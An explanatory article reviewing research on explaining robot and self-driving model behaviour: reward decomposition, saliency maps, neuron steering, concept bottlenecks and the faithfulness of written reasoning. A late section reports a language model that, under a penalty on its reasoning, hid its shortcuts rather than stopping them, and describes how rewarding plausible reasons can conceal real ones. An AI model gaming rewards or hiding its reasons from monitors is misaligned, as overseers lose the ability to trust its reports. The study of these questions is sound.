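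The arm's movement shows a belief about what the user wants, but only because that belief amounts to a choice between visible objects. The kitchen robot's belief that the dishwasher door is closed isn't a choice of this kind. If the robot curves clearly towards the dishwasher, the person will realise sooner that it isn't going to the table, but may simply be puzzled sooner. The robot still needs to tell them that it believes the door is closed.

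Movement may not even make the goal clear. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot yield or ask for clarification when its movement can't resolve an ambiguity. It also recommends that the robot move more predictably as uncertainty increases, which makes sense because an exaggerated gesture towards the wrong cup would be worse than a hesitant one.

### Expressive robots that make mistakes

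Nods, eye contact and gestures can make a robot more engaging without revealing its goal. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, August 2026) reported that errors made people more suspicious of a humanoid robot, especially an expressive one. The article describes an experiment from *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, July 2026).

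Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, nodded, gestured and said things like "uh-huh". For the others, it spoke the same script but stayed motionless and gave none of these cues. Each man chatted with the robot and then made decisions with it, such as which item would be most useful on a desert island. Pepper behaved well in two sessions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons for its advice.

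Trust fell sharply for both versions. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, the robot's influence on people's decisions fell by more than half. The researchers also measured brain activity and oxytocin, a hormone associated with social bonding. People who had more oxytocin during the expressive robot's errors trusted it less and followed its advice less often. The researchers interpret this as a sign of vigilance.

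It is less clear how much worse the expressive robot fared. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* states that trust in it fell faster and more dramatically. Ayaz and colleagues instead report that errors damaged trust in both robots, and that the difference was in how people's brains responded. The chain from brain activity to oxytocin, distrust and ignored advice comes from exploratory analyses. It was not found for the motionless robot, but each group had only about 25 men, so this is weak evidence that it was absent.

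The errors also came in the last session, when people may have been tired or bored. Topoglu and colleagues ran the sessions in a different order to check this and found small effects in the same direction. The experiment gives designers good reason to make a robot reliable before they make it charming, but it doesn't show how women would respond or whether a legible reach carries the same risk.

It might not, because a legible reach depends on the robot's actual goal, whereas Pepper's nods were scripted and carried no information about whether it had understood anything. If a robot looks at a cup only when its camera has detected the cup, a person can use that glance to spot a mistake. But if it looks at people and nods regardless of what its software has registered, they may think it has understood an instruction when it hasn't.

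## How can the behaviour of a learned controller be explained?

When a robot has learned its behaviour from data, even its developers may not know what a movement depends on. Suppose engineers trained the kitchen robot on thousands of recordings of people loading dishwashers. It might go to the dishwasher first because its camera shows a closed door, because most people in the recordings started there, or because of some detail of the kitchen that nobody has noticed. Its software would contain no plan with a condition about the door, so the engineers could not find the reason with methods that search plans for conditions.

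Engineers train such policies in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and software adjusts the policy to collect more reward. In imitation learning, software adjusts the policy until the robot's movements match recorded examples. Since such a policy does not have to store a goal, researchers have to reconstruct the reasons for the robot's actions from the policy's rewards, behaviour or internal activity.

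### Splitting the reward

Many reinforcement learning agents estimate a Q-value, written Q(s, a), for each action a they could take in situation s. The Q-value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value.

A single total hides the reasons behind it. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of a racing car that swerves, either to get closer to its goal or to avoid an obstacle. Their solution is to keep the different types of reward separate during training. The agent learns one value, Q_c, for each type of reward c, and the total is their sum:

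Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

To explain why the agent chose action a₁ over action a₂, the software subtracts the values type by type:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Suppose a hospital robot has learned to deliver medicine and can take either a slow route along a quiet corridor or a fast one through a crowded lobby.

| | Speed | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow route | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Fast route | 9 | 1 | 10 |
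| Difference | −3 | +4 | +1 |

The robot takes the slow route. It loses 3 points on speed but gains 4 on safety, so safety decides.

Real reward functions can have ten or more parts, which is too many to list. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which contains the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages of the chosen action. If the slow route also gained 1 point for saving battery, the robot could leave that out, because the 4 points for safety already outweigh the 3 lost on speed. The explanation also includes the fewest disadvantages that make every listed advantage necessary, in this case the loss of speed.

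This works only if the separate values are accurate. An earlier method, HRA, learned the value for each type of reward as if the agent would pursue only that type from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid world with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. The agent reached the square below the treasure and then kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Its separate values showed why, because they included future reward from the treasure and some gold, although its policy would never collect either. These values did cause the behaviour, but they would mislead anyone who used them to predict what the agent would collect.

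The paper's own method updates each part's value on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest total value. The separate values provably become correct when the agent can store in a table a value for every action in every situation. In the grid world, a version with a simple network also came very close to the true values.

In a simulated moon landing, the separate values showed that small rewards tied to the agent's speed and its distance from the landing pad, which the designers had added to guide learning, almost entirely determined whether it fired the main engine or did nothing near the pad. An observer would probably have assumed that the agent was mainly trying to avoid a crash, so the explanation "It fired the engine to avoid crashing" would have been plausible but not faithful.

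Researchers still use reward decomposition, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several works that combine it with other methods. For example, *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) gives a language model access to reward-decomposition explanations. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) instead split the explanation by time. Their method estimates what will happen at each step after an action, and can compare this with the outcomes of another action. For the hospital robot, it could show whether the risk in the lobby comes at the entrance or near the lifts.

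None of these methods explains how the robot came to rate the lobby as risky. The value of 1 for safety might reflect a crowd that the camera has detected or a collision there during training. The numbers also depend on how heavily the designer weighted safety. If that weight had been a quarter lower, the two routes would have tied. A policy trained purely by imitation has no reward to split.

### Showing the important moments

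An owner deciding whether to leave a robot unsupervised needs to know how it behaves in general, and watching it for hours is a slow way to find out. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, describe an algorithm that picks out short clips of an agent's most important decisions. It measures the importance of a situation s by the gap between the best and worst actions available:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

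The hospital robot's choice of route has an importance of only 11 − 10 = 1. If someone steps in front of the robot, stopping might have a value of 8 and carrying on a value of −40. That moment has an importance of 48, so the summary should include it.

Amir and Amir tested this on agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which players eat pellets in a maze while ghosts chase them. The software ran each agent through 50 games and kept the five most important moments, each in a 40-step clip that showed what led up to it. People watched summaries of agents of differing skill and chose one to play for them. They were significantly more likely to choose the better agent after watching these clips than after watching random clips or the first few the agent produced. A version that avoided near-identical clips worked even better.

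Such a summary leaves out the reasons for the agent's actions. Viewers learn that the robot stops for people, but not whether it detects people or just large moving shapes. The summary also leaves out routine behaviour, which makes up most of a robot's day. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents can look alike in their most important moments even if one is much better overall.

The formula can cause a more dangerous omission because it uses the agent's own Q-values. If a robot has never learned that hitting someone is bad, its Q-values for stopping and carrying on will be nearly the same. The formula will then rate the moment as unimportant, and the summary may omit what the owner most needs to see.

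The formula can also overrate ordinary moments. A car on an empty motorway can always steer into the barrier, so the gap between its best and worst actions is always large. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the measure is sensitive to the number of possible actions.

### Heat maps

When a policy takes camera images as input, researchers can test which parts of an image influenced its choice. One way is to blur a small patch, run the policy again and measure how much its output changes. Repeating this across the image produces a heat map, called a saliency map, in which the brightest areas mark the parts of the image that had the most influence.

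The map can look the same for different reasons, so people may misinterpret it. If the area around the dishwasher door lights up, someone might conclude that the kitchen robot noticed the door was closed, when it might instead be using the dishwasher as a landmark.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 11 papers about game-playing agents and found 46 claims based on heat maps. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, such as that it had recognised a cue and was preparing for a new race. Only three of the 46 came with any further experimental evidence.

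Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own by changing the games. This is a better test than blurring, which creates images that could never occur in the game. Moving an object produces a normal image with one meaningful difference.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. People often say that trained agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks, and researchers tested this by shifting the bricks sideways. The heat map was bright around the tunnel before the shift, and if the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the bright area faded when the bricks moved left and grew brighter when they moved right. The agent may have learned something about that part of the screen, but it had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

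The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player. Atrey and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers, froze it, repeatedly reset it to zero or made it count down. These changes made the agent play worse by different amounts, but the saliency maps stayed much the same. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but they couldn't show how the agent used it.

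Tests did not support the last explanation, that the agent watched for nearby enemies in order to avoid them, although it sounds obvious and the maps seemed to support it. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between an enemy's brightness on the maps and its distance from the player. Moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference either.

These results show that a heat map can suggest a convincing explanation that fails when someone tests it. They cover only three hypotheses about agents in two simple games, so we can't tell from them how often heat maps mislead people about robots. Atrey and colleagues recommend using heat maps to come up with hypotheses. For the kitchen robot, the next step would be to open the dishwasher door and see whether the robot still went there first.

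### Concepts inside a robot model

VLAs give researchers more information for explaining behaviour because they start out as models of images and text. Developers then train them to imitate recorded robot movements. The trained models output movements, but they may still represent words internally.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for those words in two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0. They studied the feed-forward layers, whose output is a weighted sum:

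output = Σ fᵢ(x) × wᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activity of neuron i for the current input x, and wᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron contributes. Researchers can interpret each list by checking which words in the model's vocabulary it makes more likely. For example, one neuron's list in the model π0 was built from made "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys" more likely.

The researchers sampled ten neurons from each layer of π0 and of the model it was built from. They found recognisable patterns at similar rates in both, so training on robot movements had not erased the original model's concepts. The codes for movements appeared in every layer, which suggests that the model doesn't first work out the task in words and then switch to controlling the arm.

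A neuron associated with "slow" might still have no effect on speed. To test this, Häon and colleagues chose groups of neurons related to a concept and held their activity at a fixed value while the model ran, a technique called steering. They first tried this with OpenVLA on ten simulated multi-step tasks, such as putting objects into containers. With the "fast" neurons switched on, the gripper moved 28% further on average than with the "slow" ones. The effect varied a lot between settings, and in at least one it seems to have been slightly reversed.

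The next experiment used a version of π0 on a real UR5 robot arm, with ten runs for each condition. In one task, the arm put a toy penguin in a basket, and the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths. In the other, it put a toy seal on a plate. Here the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, while the software recorded what the steered model would have done at each step. The "slow" neurons produced the slowest proposed movements.

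Häon and colleagues say their experiments give a "resounding affirmative answer" to whether such methods can help people understand and shape robot behaviour, but the results on the real arm were more mixed. Steering the "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the model already treated its normal movements as high and fast. The successes with "low" and "slow" are still informative because randomly chosen neurons had little effect. Adding the words to the instruction worked less well than steering.

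Steering can slow the arm down by forcing the "slow" neurons to be active, but this doesn't explain any particular movement. To show that these neurons were responsible when the arm moved slowly on its own, a researcher would have to check that they were active at the time, switch them off and see whether the arm sped up. The labels are also unreliable. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", which are very different explanations, and that a neuron's meaning can change between models and tasks.

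Single neurons are a crude unit in any case. A model represents more things than it has neurons in a layer, so each neuron takes part in representing several of them. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a common remedy, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild the layer's activity from a much larger set of features, with almost all of them at zero at any moment. In the notation of *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), which applies the method to driving models,

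x ≈ Dz

where x is the layer's activity, D is a dictionary with one direction per feature, and z lists how active each feature is. Because few features are active at once, each has a better chance of standing for one thing, such as closing the gripper. Häon and colleagues avoided this method because it needs a lot of data, which is scarce in robotics.

An accurate reconstruction of a model's activity can still lack information that the robot needs to act. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five VLAs in which researchers averaged a model's activity across all parts of its input. The averaged activity was easy to reconstruct but no longer contained this information.

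Information can also be present in a model without affecting what the robot does. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity, could recover the link between the instruction and the scene more than 99% of the time. The paper concludes that the fault lay later, in the part of the model that produces actions. An explanation of the robot's behaviour based on those probes would have described what the model had correctly represented rather than what caused the arm to move.

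One way to tell the difference is activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's internal activity from one run into another and see whether the action changes. For example, they could record the activity of the kitchen robot's model with the dishwasher door open, copy part of it into a run with the door closed, and check whether the robot now goes to the table. Unlike steering with an arbitrary large value, patching uses activity that the model produces in normal operation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* applies this method to two recent models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7.

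### Making the controller use concepts

Another option is to change the controller so that its decisions have to pass through concepts people understand. In September 2026, researchers from MIT and the driverless-car company Motional published such a system, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in *Nature*.

Motional's planner is a neural network trained to imitate human driving. It takes in data from cameras and laser sensors, builds a summary of the surroundings and chooses a path for the car. CW-Net replaces the planner's last layer with two new ones. The first is a classifier that uses the summary to score concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second uses those scores to decide what the car should do. The researchers trained both layers together, so that the classifier learned to recognise the concepts while the planner kept driving as before. They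 used 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

The car displays the concepts as it drives. Since the final layer acts only on the concept scores, the display shows something that determined the planner's choice. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports that CW-Net's driving performance differed by less than 1% from that of leading driving algorithms in the team's benchmarks. However, the explanations describe the modified planner, so a company has to put that planner in the car to get them.

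The researchers tested CW-Net on a real car with a safety driver, using an older experimental planner with known weaknesses. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there.

This explanation was faithful because the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" did make the car stop, even though there was no such vehicle on the road. CW-Net could not show what had triggered the concept. Tomov attributes the false trigger to the planner's training data. But the driver no longer had to guess why the car had stopped, and an engineer would know where to start looking for the cause.

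In another test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner was stopping for the cyclist. The display indicated that the cyclist played no part in the planner's decisions. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system had braked. Once the driver knew this, they became more cautious around the cyclist. CW-Net is limited to explaining the planner, so a full explanation of why the car stopped also has to include the emergency system.

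Larger online studies used driving situations recorded in Las Vegas, and MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do. MIT News mentions testing the car itself only on a private track, while Tomov says the team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas.

CW-Net can explain a decision only in terms of concepts that someone has chosen and labelled examples of. If the planner slowed down because of wet leaves and the list had no concept for them, the display would show whichever listed concepts the leaves had affected the decision through. A model that generates explanations in ordinary sentences could mention the leaves, but Tomov points out that such explanations, though easy to understand, may not be accurate.

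## Does a robot model's written reasoning show why it acted?

Some robot models write a few sentences before they move. Those sentences explain the movement only to the extent that they reflect what caused it. Suppose the kitchen robot's model writes "The dishwasher door is closed, so I will open it before collecting the cups" and the robot then drives to the dishwasher. If the text reflects what led the robot there, the person at the table can learn why it moved without anyone having to search a plan or probe a neural network.

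### Writing before moving

This embodied chain-of-thought borrows from language models, which often do better on hard questions if they write out intermediate steps first. Zawalski and colleagues applied the idea to robot control in 2024 and argued that people could read the text and correct it. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that such corrections raised success on the hardest tasks in the 2024 work from 32% to 80%.

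The driving model that Gammelli and Pavone trained writes its reasoning in three steps. It first describes the scene in a camera image, such as a fallen tree across the car's lane. It then writes a justification, for example that the next lane is clear and the dashed line allows the car to cross. Next it picks a manoeuvre from a fixed list, such as a lane change to the left. After these steps, it outputs a path of 24 points for the car to reach over the next six seconds.

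This order doesn't guarantee that the path depends on the text. The model still has the image when it outputs the path, so it could work out the path from the image alone.

### Text that helps without causing the action

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* that reasoning can be functional, meaning that it improves a robot's performance, without being faithful. It is easy to assume otherwise, because text that had no influence on the robot seems unlikely to help it.

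Researchers at the car maker Li Auto trained some driving models to write their reasoning before choosing a direction, and others to choose first and explain afterwards. In the second group, the text couldn't influence the choice because it hadn't been written yet. These models still scored slightly higher for accuracy, at 74.5 out of 100, compared with 72.1 for the models that wrote first and 73.5 for models trained without any reasoning text. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the success rates were 69.2% for acting first, 67.1% for writing first and 62.0% for no text.

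The benefit probably came from training. When a model learns to write about a scene as well as act in it, training adjusts many of the same weights for both tasks. A kitchen robot that has learned to describe closed doors may represent doors better, and it can use that representation to move even when it writes nothing. The comparison is imperfect because the order of text and action differed during training as well as in use. But it shows that a gain in performance is poor evidence that the text explains the action.

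In the models that wrote their reasoning first, the text clearly did affect the decision. When Lin and colleagues replaced it with unrelated reasoning, the score for choosing a direction fell from 72.1 to 11.8. When they randomly reversed the directions in the model's own text, the score fell to 16.8.

The same changes made much less difference in their other driving task, plotting a path to a target. The average error rose from 1.83 metres to 2.00 with unrelated text and to 1.88 with reversed directions. A model that has written "turn left" can answer a question about direction by copying that conclusion, but the details of a path must come largely from the image. The large drop in the first task also doesn't show why the model wrote "left".

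### Changing the text and changing the scene

Replacing the text in this way is an intervention test. The researcher changes a written step, leaves everything else alone and sees whether the action follows. Gammelli and Pavone describe ideally faithful reasoning as a chain:

o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

Here o is the image, z₁ the scene description, z₂ the justification, z₃ the manoeuvre and a the path. Each item depends only on the one before it. If a researcher overwrites the manoeuvre with a new one, z₃′, then

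p(a | do(z₃ = z₃′), o) = p(a | z₃′)

The word "do" marks a value that the researcher, not the model, chose. The image appears only on the left of the equation, so it no longer has any separate influence on the path. If the researcher changes the model's "keep lane" to "turn right", the car should turn right.

No practical car could meet this standard exactly. The words "turn right" don't specify the curve of the road or the position of the kerb, so the model has to get those from the image. A more realistic requirement is that the text determines which manoeuvre the car makes and the image supplies the details.

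Gammelli and Pavone use the fallen tree to illustrate a different intervention, in which someone edits the tree out of the image. A faithful policy should then stay in its lane. This tests whether the tree was the reason for the lane change, but not whether the written text played any part, since a policy that responded to the tree without using its own text would also stay in its lane.

Which test matters more depends on what someone wants from the text. A passenger who asks why the car changed lanes needs the tree to have been the real reason. An engineer who wants to correct the car by editing its text also needs the path to depend on that text. A model can pass the engineer's test but fail the passenger's. For example, a shadow might lead the model to write that a tree is blocking the lane, and the car would then follow the text and swerve even though the lane is clear.

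### Two driving models and a robot arm

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran intervention tests on driving models in the CARLA simulator. They first measured how often each model's stated intention, such as slowing down, matched what the car did. ORION's driving matched its text between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the situation and the distance. For Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, the rate fell as low as 13% when the car approached a stopped vehicle. On this evidence, ORION's text looks like the better explanation.

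The interventions reversed that impression. The researchers took reasoning that ORION had written before braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. This shortened the planned path at 81.9% of steps, so the text had an effect. But the same words in random order shortened it at 81.4% of steps, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over did so at 90.4%, with nearly twice the effect. ORION's text therefore didn't influence the path through its meaning. The text and the path probably agreed because both responded to the same image.

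Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On the same empty road, text about a car ahead made it travel 20.1 metres less over 5.9 seconds, and text about a pedestrian 14.9 metres less. Text that called for acceleration lengthened its planned paths. Much of its poor agreement score came from timing, because the car often braked early and was already crawling while the text still called for it to slow down.

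A model that follows its written reasoning will also follow mistakes in it. Nguyen and colleagues placed a simulated pedestrian near the kerb, and Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time when it used its own text. When they inserted text stating that the road was clear, it hit the pedestrian in all four trials. The same false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane, presumably because the image left little doubt that the lane was blocked. Alpamayo's developers trained it on real roads, and the unfamiliar simulated images may have made it rely on text more than usual. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits.

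Robot arms can be less responsive to changes in the model's written reasoning. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated arm, and ran the same 100 episodes with each kind of text.

| Text supplied to the model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Its own reasoning with actions reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
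| Gibberish | 90% |
| No text | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although 100 episodes are too few to rule out effects of up to about ten percentage points. The text did alter the movements. For example, the gripper commands differed from the original run 19% of the time with correct reasoning and 22% of the time with gibberish. But the changes had no clear relation to what the text described.

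In a larger set of runs, Karnik and colleagues compared written intentions to grasp or release with what the arm's fingers did next. The fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and didn't move detectably in the rest. Some of the cases without movement don't contradict the text. Each piece of text covers only the next ten movement steps, so the arm may still have been reaching for the object, or the gripper may already have been closed. The opposite movements are harder to reconcile with the stated intentions.

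Yet the same model can depend heavily on its written reasoning in other circumstances. When Trinh and colleagues gave DeepThinkVLA instructions that named the wrong object, its success rate fell, and supplying the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of that loss. The two results are compatible, because the model may not need the reasoning to identify the object when the instruction already names it correctly. If the instruction is wrong, the right name appears only in the reasoning. A single experiment therefore can't establish that a model's reasoning is faithful in general, because the reasoning's influence depends on what other information the model has.

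### Checking that the steps agree

Intervention tests require many repeated runs and control over the model's text, and Gammelli and Pavone consider them impractical to build directly into training. They propose a weaker check that needs only the image, the text and the path. It tests whether five pairs of steps agree.

| Pair | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Image and scene description | The things described are in the image |
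| Scene description and justification | The justification follows from the scene |
| Justification and manoeuvre | The manoeuvre fits the justification |
| Manoeuvre and path | The path carries out the manoeuvre |
| Justification and path | The path does what the justification implies |

The last pair covers cases where a path fits a vague manoeuvre such as "adapt speed" but speeds up when the justification calls for slowing down.

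Each pair scores 1 if it agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and the overall score is the product of the five, so a single contradiction makes it 0. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but then planned to speed up, so its text can't be a good explanation of the path it planned.

Gammelli and Pavone prove that a faithful model must pass the check, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes and the model draws sensible conclusions. If each step comes from the one before it, the steps have to agree. The second assumption is needed because a model that always turned right after writing "turn left" would satisfy the equation for the intervention test but fail this check. Rejecting such text does little harm, since a passenger would have no use for it.

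A model can pass the five-part check even if its written reasoning didn't cause its action, because it can choose its path from the image and separately write an account that fits. The finished text and path would look the same either way. ORION has this problem for at least one of the links. Its stated intentions mostly agreed with its driving, but scrambling the words didn't change how it drove.

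### Better driving without better reasoning

Developers often train a driving model to imitate people and then improve it with reinforcement learning, which mainly rewards good paths. If the model's written reasoning guides its driving, better paths should come with better reasoning. Gammelli and Pavone tested this on 200 samples by comparing versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the reasoning differed in substance between versions and whether each version's reasoning matched the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the one a human driver had taken.

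Steering improved most reliably where the newer text was better, but it also improved in some cases where neither text matched the scene and in others where the older text was better. Speed control also improved whether or not the text matched the scene, as long as the two versions' texts were similar. The groups were small, and the comparison didn't test whether the text caused the path. Still, the results suggest that training can improve a model's driving other than through its written reasoning.

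In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which things in a traffic scene affect the car. For example, a green light might be the reason the car is moving, while a van parked at the roadside is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no more likely to plan accurate paths when the researchers described a change to the scene, such as the light turning red. Some overreacted to the change, and others planned much the same path as before. Answering set questions isn't the same as writing reasons while driving, but a model's fluent account of a junction is a poor guide to how it will drive through it.

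### Training a model to be consistent

Gammelli and Pavone next tried to improve the reasoning itself. They had the language model Gemini judge the five pairs in 40,000 examples, then used its verdicts to train a smaller model, Pinocchio, as a critic. On 100 examples that four people also judged, Gemini's verdicts matched the human majority 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair.

During reinforcement learning, the driving model received a reward for an accurate path and another for consistent reasoning:

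reward = −(path error) + Σ log c(u, v)

Here c(u, v) is the critic's estimate of the probability that steps u and v agree, and the sum covers all five pairs. The logarithm is close to zero when the critic is confident of agreement and strongly negative when it isn't, so contradictions are costly. (A third reward, with the same weight as the other two, was for keeping to the required format.)

On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, all five pairs agreed in 61.4% of cases, compared with 57.5% for a model trained to write reasoning similar to an expert's and 43.4% for one trained only on path accuracy. The paper reports these differences as faithfulness improvements of 4% and 18%, both of which are percentage points. But the model with 61.4% agreement had a path error about 4% higher than that of the model trained only on path accuracy.

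To test rare situations, the researchers used Gemini to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. They counted the scenes in which a model's text and path both responded properly and the text gave the hazard as the reason. Their model did this in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%, the reported 1.6-fold improvement. That is about five scenes against three, so different outcomes in a couple of scenes would have erased the advantage.

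When path and text were scored separately, the new model's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, or about 21. In roughly 16 of those, its text did not correctly explain the response. Even a model trained for consistency usually failed to give the right reason when it reacted to something unusual, which is when a passenger is most likely to want one.

### Can rewarding good reasons hide the real ones?

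Agreement may also have improved because the model changed its text to fit its driving, rather than its driving to fit its text. Either change can earn the critic's reward. Suppose a car has learned to slow down near a certain kind of advertising board because such boards often stood before sharp bends in its training data. If it wrote "slowing for the advertising board", the critic would probably mark the justification as a poor fit for the scene. Training would then push the model towards a more plausible justification, such as "slowing for the bend". The score would rise, but the car would still slow down for the boards, and its text would no longer show an engineer why.

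*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case in a language model. In a Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the text would have thought the problem was mostly solved. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

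This was not a robot experiment, and the comparison with Pinocchio is imperfect. Pinocchio evaluates the path and the image as well as the text, so a driving model can't satisfy it just by leaving things out. If the car brakes and the text describes a clear road, the critic should detect the mismatch. But it can't detect a false reason that fits both the scene and the path, and training rewards the model for producing one.

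The scoring makes this worry harder to dismiss, because Gemini both supplied the verdicts that trained the critic and judged the final results. A model that had learned to write reasons Gemini rates highly would score well whether or not those reasons were why it acted. The human check covered examples collected before any model had been trained to score well with the critic.

Training can probably also strengthen the causal link between a model's text and its actions. Alpamayo 1.5's developers used reinforcement learning specifically to align the two, and Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted text affected it three to five times as strongly as it affected the earlier Alpamayo R1. Version 1.5 also had more training data and a stronger underlying model, so it is uncertain how much the reinforcement learning contributed. DeepThinkVLA went through training with a similar aim and still performed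 as well when gibberish replaced its reasoning. Developers can test for the link by overwriting the text after training and checking whether the driving changes, as long as they keep those tests out of the reward so that the model can't learn to pass them. Gammelli and Pavone's agreement scores can't replace such tests. One of their comparison models received a reward based on swapping its reasoning, and all five pairs agreed in only 43.9% of its cases, but that score doesn't show whether its text had gained more influence over its path.

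### Checking while the robot works

A developer can also leave the model as it is and check its output before the robot moves. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) do this for a simulated robot arm in *Do What You Say*. They noticed that the written plan was often right while the movement was wrong. For example, the model might write that it needed to pick up the soup, but then grasp the cream cheese instead.

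In their method, the model writes the next step of its plan and then generates ten candidate sequences of movements. The software runs each candidate in a copy of the simulator to predict how the scene will look afterwards. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that can interpret images, then compares the predicted result with the written step. The robot carries out the first candidate that GPT-4o approves.

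Wu and colleagues tested this on ten long household tasks, such as putting two groceries in a basket, with 50 trials of each. The arm succeeded in 94% to 97% of trials, depending on the training data. They also changed the wording, the objects and the camera position. Success fell to 45% with the hardest change, a new camera position and background, but was still more than 17 percentage points higher than with the next-best method. On new combinations of familiar tasks, the method outperformed earlier work by up to 15%.

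Wu and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the robot's movements achieve what its plan describes. Someone standing nearby can then read "pick up the soup" and know which object the arm will reach for. In a sense, the check also makes the plan a cause of the movement, because a different plan would lead GPT-4o to approve a different candidate. But the check can't explain why the model planned to pick up the soup before the butter.

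The method has not been tested in a real kitchen, where the software would have no perfect copy of the room for trying out movements. It would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital replica, and errors in either could lead it to approve the wrong movement. The method also fails when none of the ten candidates is good, and GPT-4o sometimes misjudges details such as whether the gripper is holding the object.

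Karnik and colleagues correct the text instead of the movement. As the model writes, a second model estimates the probability that the finished reasoning will be correct, meaning that it matches the scene and proposes suitable behaviour. If the estimate drops too low, the software steers the model towards words that would raise it. With Alpamayo 1.5, this increased the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. In the 300 simulated drives where the original model had strayed furthest from the human driver's path, the method cut the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 drives, the rate fell from 16.2% to 15.3%, which was not statistically significant.

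The same method improved DeepThinkVLA's text about as much. Its statements about whether it was holding an object went from 69.3% correct to 90.2%. Its success rate barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%, as expected, since the arm works just as well when the reasoning text is gibberish. This could make matters worse for a person reading the text, which would become more believable without becoming a better guide to what the arm was about to do.

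### Reasoning without text

Writing out reasoning also takes time, which matters when a robot has to react quickly. If most of the benefit comes from training, a developer may prefer to drop the text once the robot is in use. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) describes a method that does this by bringing the model's internal representation of actions closer to that of sentences about physical reasoning during training. The developer then removes the extra components, so the finished robot runs as fast as it would have without them but writes no reasoning.

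Other models still reason before each movement, but in vectors, which are lists of numbers. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that sentences are too coarse to control a robot. An instruction to finish one subtask and then start another may cover many movements without determining the next one. Their model produces a short series of vectors and uses them to generate its movements. On two real robots, its average success rate on subtasks was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than that of π0.5, a leading model without this step.

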